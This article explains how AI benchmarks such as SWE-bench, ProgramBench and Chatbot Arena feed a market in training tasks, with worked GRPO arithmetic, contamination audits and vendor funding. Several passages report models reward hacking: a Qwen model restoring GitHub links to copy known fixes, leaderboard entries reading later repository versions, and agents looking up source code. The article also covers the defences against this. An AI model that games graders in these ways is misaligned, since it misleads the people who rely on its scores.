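# Benchmark makers as data sellers: how tests of AI models give rise to companies that sell training data and environments

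## How a test for an AI model becomes training material

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Since about 2024, the companies that build the leading models (AI laboratories) have also trained their models on automatically scored tasks of the same kind. They write many of these tasks themselves and buy others from data vendors, which sell training data, tasks, or the simulated software in which a model attempts them. The founders of some vendors had already made a well-known benchmark. Other vendors publish their own benchmarks, which also serve as advertisements.

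Benchmarks and training material overlap because a modern benchmark task comes with a program that can score any number of attempts, and current training methods rely on a score for every attempt.

### The parts of a task

The standard example comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair that began at Princeton University. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Behind each task lies a real episode. A user reported a bug or asked for a feature, and a programmer later resolved the report with a change to the code that also touched the project's tests. The benchmark uses the project as it stood before that change. A task therefore contains:

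- the repository (the project's whole body of code) at a fixed commit, meaning one particular saved version;
- the text of the bug report;
- "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the programmer's fix is in;
- "pass-to-pass" tests, which already pass and have to keep passing, so that a repair cannot break something else.

The model gets the report, which averages about 195 words, and the code, which averages some 438,000 lines. The programmer's own fix changed 33 lines on average. The model returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. A script then restores the repository to the commit specified for the task, installs it, adds the tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The attempt succeeds only if all of the task's tests pass, and a patch that cannot be applied scores zero.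 The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. When SWE-bench came out, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

A task here is one prompt together with its grader (or verifier), which scores the attempt. For software repair the grader is a test suite, but it can also be a written rubric that a second model applies, or a check on the state of a program. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a model that books flights. The model may say it has booked the flight, but the score depends on whether the reservation is in the database.

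The task is set inside a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, named after the training method explained below. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI, define an RL environment as the actions the model can take plus the surroundings that determine what those actions do. For the repair task, this is an operating system with the repository on it and tools to read, edit and run code. Many people use "environment" to include the tasks as well. The number of tasks per environment varies. A copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one, because setting up another repository takes little effort.

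The last part is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. A score always depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can change it greatly. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from a course on training language models, cites an extreme case from the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one environment with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one.

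### Measuring, training and imitating

This package can be used for more than measurement. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, describes each environment in its software library's documentation as a dataset of task inputs, a harness and a scoring function. It lists training, evaluation and generating synthetic data among the uses. These three uses differ in what happens after the scoring function returns a result.

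In measurement, testers record the result and leave the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the result becomes a reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to favour the attempts that scored well. In imitation, a model makes many attempts, and a model is then trained on the text of those that passed the test, which serve as worked solutions. *R2E-Gym* (2025) did this with repair tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 3,321 successful attempts on 2,048 tasks, and smaller open models learned to reproduce its reasoning and actions step by step. *SWE-smith* (2025) used the same method, training a student model only on a strong model's successful attempts.

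Imitation needs one good attempt per task, so it suits tasks where good attempts are easy to get but a trustworthy grader is hard to get. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. But the tasks are mainly used for reinforcement learning. An employee of one environment company estimated that requests for reinforcement learning were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

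Recent models are trained on tasks in almost the same format as SWE-bench. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek mined millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes from GitHub and had an automated agent build a working environment for each. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the programmer's fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others, the same condition SWE-bench uses. The model trained on 24,667 such coding tasks. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, with even the same names for the two lists of tests. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team mined real fixes and also planted bugs in working code, keeping those that made existing tests fail. It ended with about 800,000 tasks. *SWE-Factory* (2025) offers its pipeline for making both training data and benchmarks. In trials, the pipeline turned 269 of 671 bug reports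 into valid tasks at an average of 4.5 cents each.

Training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark differs from training on the benchmark itself. If a benchmark's own tasks or answers get into the training data, which is called contamination, the model's score may reflect memory. To avoid this, Jimenez and colleagues took the 19,000 training examples they released with SWE-bench from 37 projects that the test does not use. The Qwen team removed tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks it planned to report. A benchmark maker can also keep some tasks secret, as a held-out set, so that nobody can train on them.

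None of these precautions prevents hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a model or its training to raise its score on a chosen benchmark. According to Lambert, laboratories hill-climb on about 50 prioritised evaluations and publish results for some of them. The gains can transfer poorly to different tasks, even within one field. The Qwen team found that a model trained on attempts from one coding harness improved steadily in that harness and much less in others.

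### What a group of attempts teaches

A reinforcement learning algorithm must determine how much credit each attempt gets, and passing a hard task should earn much more than passing a trivial one. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the expected score. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the others.

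Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the repair task and two of them pass.

1. The grader gives each passing attempt a reward of 1 and each failing attempt 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The standard deviation of the eight rewards, a measure of their spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
3. Each attempt receives an advantage: its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. For a pass this is (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and for a failure (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.
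4. The algorithm attaches that number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens of passing attempts become more probable and those of failing attempts less so.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, with two at +1.73 balancing six at −0.58. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.) The algorithm keeps each update small by capping how much it can gain from changing a token's probability and by penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

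The credit is crude, since a passing attempt may contain fifty useful steps and ten pointless ones, and all of them get +1.73. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gave better results but requires a grader that can judge steps. The simpler version needs only a pass or fail result. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes that version with a verifier that returns 1 or 0, as a SWE-bench-style test suite does.

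The same arithmetic for other results in a group of eight:

| Attempts that pass | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows matter most for the market in tasks. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor.) The laboratory has paid to run eight attempts that contribute nothing to the model's training. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a limitation of GRPO that is most apparent on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

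Rare results get extra weight because the method divides by the spread of the scores, which is small when nearly all the results are the same. A single success in eight attempts is 0.875 above the mean and gets an advantage of 2.65. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias toward questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

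### Tasks at the edge of ability

So a training task is useful only while the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Groups this large make sense because at a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 15% of the time, while a group of 64 contains one about 73% of the time. Barber and Denain also describe dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%, probably because harder tasks leave more to gain. GRPO alone doesn't require this, since eight attempts at such a task all pass only about 6% of the time.

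Laboratories therefore filter tasks by how often a model solves them. For its general-purpose training, DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 tries, which left 4,417. The Qwen team estimated a pass rate for every repair task and removed the very easy ones, along with failures that looked like noise.

Benchmark makers aim for much the same range of difficulty. A benchmark can't separate the leading models if they all fail everything, or if they pass nearly everything, which is called saturation. Anthropic advises starting a test of new abilities at a low pass rate, to give developers "a hill to climb", and warns that a task no strong model passes in 100 tries is usually broken. A founder cited by Barber and Denain had the same worry about training tasks, because a task with a 0% pass rate may be impossible unless a person has solved it blind.

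A good benchmark is not always good training material. A benchmark can be useful while it is still too hard for current models, as SWE-bench was. The best model of 2023 resolved under 2% of it, so most groups of eight attempts would probably have scored all zeros. A few hundred carefully checked tasks can also make a respected benchmark, but training takes tens of thousands. And the right difficulty changes as models improve, so a vendor has to find it again for each new model. An interviewee of Barber and Denain described tasks with a 0% success rate becoming learnable after some training on others. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made a small model's right answers more consistent without raising the chance that at least one of many tries was right, which suggests that training mostly sharpened what the model could already do. But that result came from one model with 7 billion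 parameters, tested on school and competition mathematics.

Finding it requires a sense of what current models can nearly do, and a grader that they cannot fool. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, damages training more than it damages a test. In a benchmark it inflates one number, but in a training group a cheating attempt earns the same +1.73 as a genuine repair, and the algorithm makes the cheat more likely next time. The Qwen team, for example, had deleted the later versions of each repository, which contain the real fix, and cut the links back to GitHub. As training went on, the model learned to restore the links or download the project again and look up the answer. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository address with a download tool, and found no more such cheating when it inspected the attempts by hand.

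Barber and Denain's interviewees said robustness against reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and several thought that writing good tasks had little to do with machine learning expertise. One researcher guessed that the best task writers are "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". This is one person's opinion in a young industry, though the arithmetic above gives it some support.

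### From human ratings to automatic graders

This demand is recent. In the first years of chatbots, laboratories relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and laboratories trained the chatbot to raise the predicted rating. Lambert argues that popular benchmarks mirror the training methods of their day. The tests of 2022 and 2023 fit this pattern, since many relied on a judging model or the public to choose the better of two answers. Such preferences give a company little to sell as a task with a definite solution.

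Barber and Denain date the change to OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeekMath*, from earlier that year, is an intermediate case because its questions had definite answers but a trained reward model still scored the attempts. DeepSeek's R1 model then applied the group-based method at a larger scale. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was spending more than 10% as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It reported that performance kept improving with the extra spending.

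Mathematics and code came first because their answers were easy to grade. Tasks have since spread to office work, such as updating customer records, filing expense reports or building a pivot table in a copy of Excel. Each new field needs its own simulated software and its own experts to write tasks, and laboratories began to buy this work. Human judgement still plays a part. The Qwen team, for example, still ranks candidate answers with a judging model that scores style and usefulness.

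### How benchmark makers meet the market

Benchmark makers have entered this market in several ways. Some left to start companies. Former staff of Epoch AI, the institute behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, founded Mechanize, which sells RL environments. In other cases the benchmark itself became a company. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, began as a university project.

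Vendors also publish benchmarks in the fields where they sell. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* presents the firm as a builder of both benchmarks and training environments, and its front page features a test of company-acquisition work. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) lists four top US laboratories among the firm's customers. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, lists Polymath as a builder of simulated workplaces for training, and Polymath has also released a benchmark that takes place in an imaginary software company. Y Combinator's profile of another vendor, *idler*, opens with the offer to "Hill-climb any benchmark, for any model, in any domain."

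Other benchmark makers stay in research and give their work away. Jimenez and colleagues publicly released the SWE-bench tasks, grading code and training examples, and laboratories and vendors adopted the format without having to buy anything from Princeton.

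## SWE-bench: a university benchmark that other organisations built on

SWE-bench owes its design partly to a small budget. OpenAI had people write the tests for HumanEval, an earlier benchmark of short coding exercises. John Yang, then a master's student at Princeton, and Carlos Jimenez, a doctoral student there, couldn't afford to do the same. Yang recalled in *Benchtalks #2* (2026), part of an interview series from Snorkel AI, which sells training data, that the two sketched an alternative on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023. They would use tests that programmers had already written for their own projects.

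Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers review and merge if they accept it. The researchers removed requests that didn't meet the conditions for a repair task or failed to install, which left 2,294, about one in 40.

Yang says that finding the tasks was easy, but getting the same result on every computer took the next three or four months. The first release still had this problem. Later the team and OpenAI moved the tasks into containers, sealed packages that hold the code and everything it needs to run. Containers also suit training, because a laboratory that runs thousands of attempts needs every copy of a task to behave the same way.

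The models of 2023 failed almost all of the tasks. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of them, and only 4.8% when the researchers gave it the exact files that the programmer's fix had changed. Some people told Yang that the benchmark looked impossible.

### Devin brings attention

Few companies took notice of SWE-bench for the first five months, until the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a software development agent (a model that works through a job in steps, using tools), in March 2024. According to Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap*, a podcast episode with Yang, someone at Cognition had emailed Yang two weeks before the launch, saying the company had "a good number".

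Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported a SWE-bench score of 13.86%, against a previous best of 1.96%. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks, a random quarter of the benchmark. Claude 2, which had set the previous best, received the bug report and a selection of files, and had to write its patch in one go. Devin could explore the repository, run code and correct its mistakes for up to 45 minutes, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. Some of the sevenfold jump therefore came from the harness. Even so, the result gave SWE-bench a score worth advertising and left plenty of room for improvement.

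Cognition's engineers also spotted the problems that would discredit the benchmark two years later. One task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, required an error message whose exact wording a model had no way to work out. The models inside Devin had trained on the same public repositories that the benchmark used. A repository's saved history can also contain the fix, so Cognition deleted the later versions and removed the link to GitHub, as the Qwen team did afterwards.

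### OpenAI pays for quality control

OpenAI wanted the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track whether its models are becoming dangerous. Unfair tasks make a model look less capable than it is, and when tracking danger, underestimating a model's abilities is worse than overestimating them.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had reported that the software ignored a certain setting. To pass, a model had to add a warning that the setting would soon be removed, using the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't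 see.

The screening rejected 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. OpenAI's own model, GPT-4o, scored 33.2% on Verified, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase wasn't due only to an easier mix of tasks. Verified still consists mostly of small jobs. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

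Jimenez and Yang co-authored Verified. Laboratories soon quoted a score on it with nearly every major release. The idea and the raw tasks came from a university, but a laboratory with a stake in the results paid for the checking that made the benchmark a standard.

### Turning the test into training material

SWE-bench's method can also produce training tasks, but it scales badly. Few pull requests pass the filters, and installing each old version of a project separately takes a lot of human labour. The 19,000 training examples that Jimenez and colleagues released with the benchmark lack working tests, so a model can imitate their fixes but a grader cannot score new attempts. The team's model, trained this way, resolved 0.70% of SWE-bench. SWE-Gym, which another group released in 2024, has working tests but only about 2,400 tasks from 11 projects.

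Yang, Jimenez and others reversed the order of work in *SWE-smith*. They installed a recent version of each project once and then broke it many times:

1. An agent installs the project and runs its tests. A person checks the installation, which takes about seven minutes.
2. Software then damages the code in one of several ways. A language model inserts a bug or rewrites a function from its description, a simpler program deletes a condition or swaps an operator, or a model undoes an old pull request. Some tasks combine several small bugs.
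3. The team runs the project's tests and keeps a bug only if it breaks at least one test that used to pass.
4. A language model writes a bug report from the damaged code and the output of the failing tests.

This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. That is under three cents a task, though the total covers written bug reports for only 10,000 of them. Tasks from the same project share a container, so the set takes up 295 gigabytes. Using a separate container for every task, as SWE-bench does, would take at least 50 terabytes.

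The team had strong models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, make 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks. About 36% succeeded. The team kept at most three successful attempts per task, 5,016 in total, and trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to imitate them. Its score on Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, a record at the time for open-weight models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% in the same harness.

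The 128 projects include none of the 12 in SWE-bench, so the gain didn't come from practising on the test's own code. The tasks still closely resemble the test's, which seems to help a little. A smaller student model scored 9.2% after training on attempts at undone pull requests, the tasks most like SWE-bench's, and 5.7% after training on attempts at bugs that a model had inserted on request. But training on attempts at mechanically produced bugs, which cost almost nothing to make, led to a score of 8.6%, within the margin of error of the best result.

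Other groups collected real code changes on a larger scale. *SWE-Dev* (2025) used the Princeton method with minor modifications, had a language model write the tests, and produced 38,000 training tasks from 4,413 repositories. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) collected 100,000 tasks from about 5,200 repositories, and each task has the two lists of tests that SWE-bench introduced. The paper presents the collection as the largest verified software-engineering "benchmark", although the tasks are meant for training.

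Vendors sell tasks in the same format as SWE-bench. Free recipes can produce such tasks for a few cents each, so vendors presumably have to charge for what the recipes lack, such as private code, harder tasks, or graders that a model can't fool.

### The makers stay in research

None of SWE-bench's makers appears to have founded a company that sells data, unlike the founders of Mechanize. Yang, now a doctoral student at Stanford, lists several benchmarks and tools on a personal page but no company. Jimenez, who finished a doctorate and works as an AI researcher, doesn't mention one either. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's research laboratory FAIR as an affiliation for Yang and two other members of the SWE-bench team, Kilian Lieret and Ofir Press.

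The team stayed out of the data trade but still has ties to industry. OpenAI funded SWE-bench Verified, and Meta now supports the newest benchmark. Snorkel AI interviewed Yang and has set aside $3 million in grants for people who build benchmarks. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) also released Senior SWE-Bench with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The best models failed more than 75% of its tasks.

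The makers of SWE-bench also did not control its name. Scale AI, a large data vendor, called its own benchmark SWE-Bench Pro without Yang's approval, but Yang told Latent Space that this was fine and praised the benchmark.

With *SWE-smith*, though, the roles of examiner and training supplier overlapped before anyone on the team had sold anything.

### Copied fixes, faulty tests and leaked answers

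The team's leaderboard has received more than 300 entries. The team began to require full logs of each attempt so that outsiders could check the entries. Researchers at FAIR then found that some models had solved tasks by looking at later versions of the project, the same route that Cognition had closed in 2024. Yang told Snorkel AI that many entrants hadn't reported this because they hadn't noticed it.

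In November 2025 Yang wrote a script to look for copied answers. It removes comments from a patch and checks whether every block of the programmer's original fix appears in it word for word. On Verified, SWE-bench (2025) reported an average match of 6.7%, or about 34 of 500 tasks. No entry matched more than 13% except Honeycomb, which matched 78.7%. Honeycomb's file held 2,236 answers instead of 500, and most of the extra ones seemed to be the official fixes, uploaded by mistake. On the 500 answers that counted, its match was 3.2%. The team planned to question any future entry above 20%. The script makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it would not catch a model that remembered a fix and reworded it.

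OpenAI looked for memory more directly. By early 2026 the best score on Verified had crept from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know what explained the remaining failures. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it picked 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

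- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the bug report never mentioned. A test for Pylint, a program that checks code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. A correct fix that uses another name crashes.
- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but the programmer's change had dealt with three, and the tests cover all three.
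- The other seven had assorted faults.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, barely above the best one reported. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of tasks were flawed, which would allow a score of 90% or more. OpenAI's reviewers could spot faults more easily because they had a strong model's failed attempts to look at. They didn't examine the other 362 tasks, but o3 solved those reliably, so the tests for each must accept at least one solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives the old estimate, now under the label "Flawed".

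GPT-5.2 showed signs of contamination by solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for a Django login function from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's fix when given only the task's identification number.

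This is good evidence that the models had met some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how many points each model owed to memory, or that anyone cheated. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI said that benchmark makers usually add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets laboratories filter the benchmark out of their training data. The original repositories on GitHub contain no such string. Using these free repositories made SWE-bench affordable in 2023, but it also meant that the answers were already public.

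OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, and urged other developers to stop too.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A fair and uncontaminated test suite could still pass code that no project would want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models for 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, and gave a reason for each refusal.

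METR mixed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before, in with the models' patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these fixes, so some refusals reflect changing taste or chance. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. Some patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had passed the tests even though they failed to fix the reported bug or broke other code.

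METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores, but this result is weak because it shrinks and loses statistical significance when the sample includes only models that led the field at their release. The evidence for the gap itself is much stronger, and the gap appeared in all three projects.

The models had one try and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults, and it doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what models can do. The newest model in the sample, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well over a year old. The study improved on an earlier one in which METR's own staff reviewed a single model's work on 18 tasks. Human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the new sample, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

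### The successors and what their makers sell

The best-known successors come from organisations with different businesses, and they also differ in what counts as success.

| Benchmark | Maker | The maker's business | What decides success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Scale AI | Sells training data to laboratories | Tests taken from the project's history |
| FrontierCode | Cognition | Sells Devin, a coding agent | Hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric |
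| ProgramBench | Yang and colleagues, mostly at Meta | Meta trains its own models | Whether a rebuilt program behaves like the original |

**SWE-Bench Pro** stays closest to the Princeton design. clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* reports that the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and that Scale AI has published 731 of them. Part of the benchmark uses companies' private code, and other parts use code under licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source. devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified* explains that Scale AI chose both because laboratories are less likely to have trained on them. The tasks are also bigger, averaging 107 changed lines across about four files.

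When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro because it had questioned models and found far less memorised material from Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that it would track Pro too, running every model in the same harness.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation within the year, after another audit led it to estimate that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Most of the faults were familiar, such as tests that demand unstated details and descriptions that omit requirements. An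 independent audit reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written.

The best score is suspiciously high for a benchmark with that many faults. Only about 4% of the tasks by the agents' count, or 9% by the engineers', are broken in a way that makes them too lenient. If models failed all the other broken tasks, the top score would be about 77% at most. The leading model must have passed some of the unfair tasks, perhaps by guessing a function's name correctly, remembering the answer or looking it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

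The private portion of SWE-bench Pro protects against memorised answers, but outsiders can't inspect it for faulty tests. Problems in the public portion suggest that it needs inspection. Scale AI also sells training data to the laboratories whose models it tests.

**FrontierCode** tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch, the question METR raised. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. By comparison, *SWE-smith* needed 20 hours for 50,000 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check the patch's behaviour, and a rubric written by the maintainer covers matters such as style and the project's conventions.

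Cognition launched version 2.0 in October 2026. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. Cognition can profit from the tasks without selling them. Devin runs on language models, so the company presumably gains if laboratories compete to build models that write code maintainers accept. It also gains if buyers come to judge coding agents by the standard it has set.

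In **ProgramBench**, Yang and colleagues replace the bug report with a finished program and its user documentation. The model must write a program that behaves the same way, without seeing the source code. It can use any programming language but has no internet access. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite.

An agent builds the grader by running the original program on many inputs and recording what happens. This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. The design removes the fault OpenAI found in Pylint's tests, because a model can run the original program and see what result any test will require. The tests also don't depend on how a model names or organises its code.

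Cheating was harder to rule out. In a trial with internet access, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 20 to 36% of the attempts by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57% of these models' tasks, in some cases over whether the rules covered a particular website. The team decided to keep internet access disabled.

None of the nine models in the May 2026 paper fully rebuilt a program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. About a week later, GPT-5.5 became the first model to fully rebuild one, a program that fills the screen with falling characters. In the interview published that June, Yang guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year to a year and a half. Yang and colleagues note that the pipeline behind ProgramBench needs only a repository that compiles into a working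 program, and can produce training data as well as tests.

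## Chatbot Arena: a university leaderboard that became a company

The makers of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes, turned their benchmark into a company. SWE-bench's makers, by contrast, stayed in research while other organisations built on their format. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It became LMArena in 2025 and Arena in January 2026. That October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

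Arena has no fixed set of tasks. Visitors ask their own questions and grade the answers, so there is no answer key to leak. But a developer can still learn what voters like, and entering many versions of a model gives it more chances of a lucky score.

### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons to choose the first answer, choose the second, declare a tie or reject both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this keeps people from judging a model by its reputation.

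A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that sports rankings also use. It gives each AI model a positive number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A program looks for the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never matched against each other, as long as a chain of common opponents links them.

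For the leaderboard, Arena converts strengths into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. In terms of the ratings R(A) and R(B), the same formula reads

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

If A is rated 1300 and B is rated 1200, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.562, A wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. With a 10-point lead, A would win only 51.4% of the time.

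A rating measures what voters prefer, which may not be what is correct. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that the votes agreed well with expert raters. Surge AI, a data vendor that competes with Arena, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters chose an answer about *The Wizard of Oz* with an invented line of dialogue. Surge AI has a commercial reason to find fault, and even careful raters will often differ when they have four buttons to choose from. Still, few visitors are likely to check a confident answer before they vote.

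Arena tries to correct for some voter biases. It offers rankings that filter out the effect of length and formatting. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles halfway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the developer whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation.

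### From student project to $3.1 billion

In April 2025 the team announced that it was starting a company. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* names its leaders as Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both recently researchers at Berkeley, and their adviser Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the data company Databricks. LMArena admitted that it hadn't fully worked out a business model, but it expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations that would speed up their development. It had good reason to expect this, because by the end of that month the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones.

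Investors put in $100 million the next month. SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025) cites Bloomberg for the $600 million valuation. The venture capital firm a16z and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the round. A partner at Lightspeed, another investor, called the site "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" in LMArena's announcement.

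| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

Reuters reported the January valuation, and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the October figures. Annualised revenue projects a recent month's or quarter's revenue over a whole year, so the company may not have taken in $100 million.

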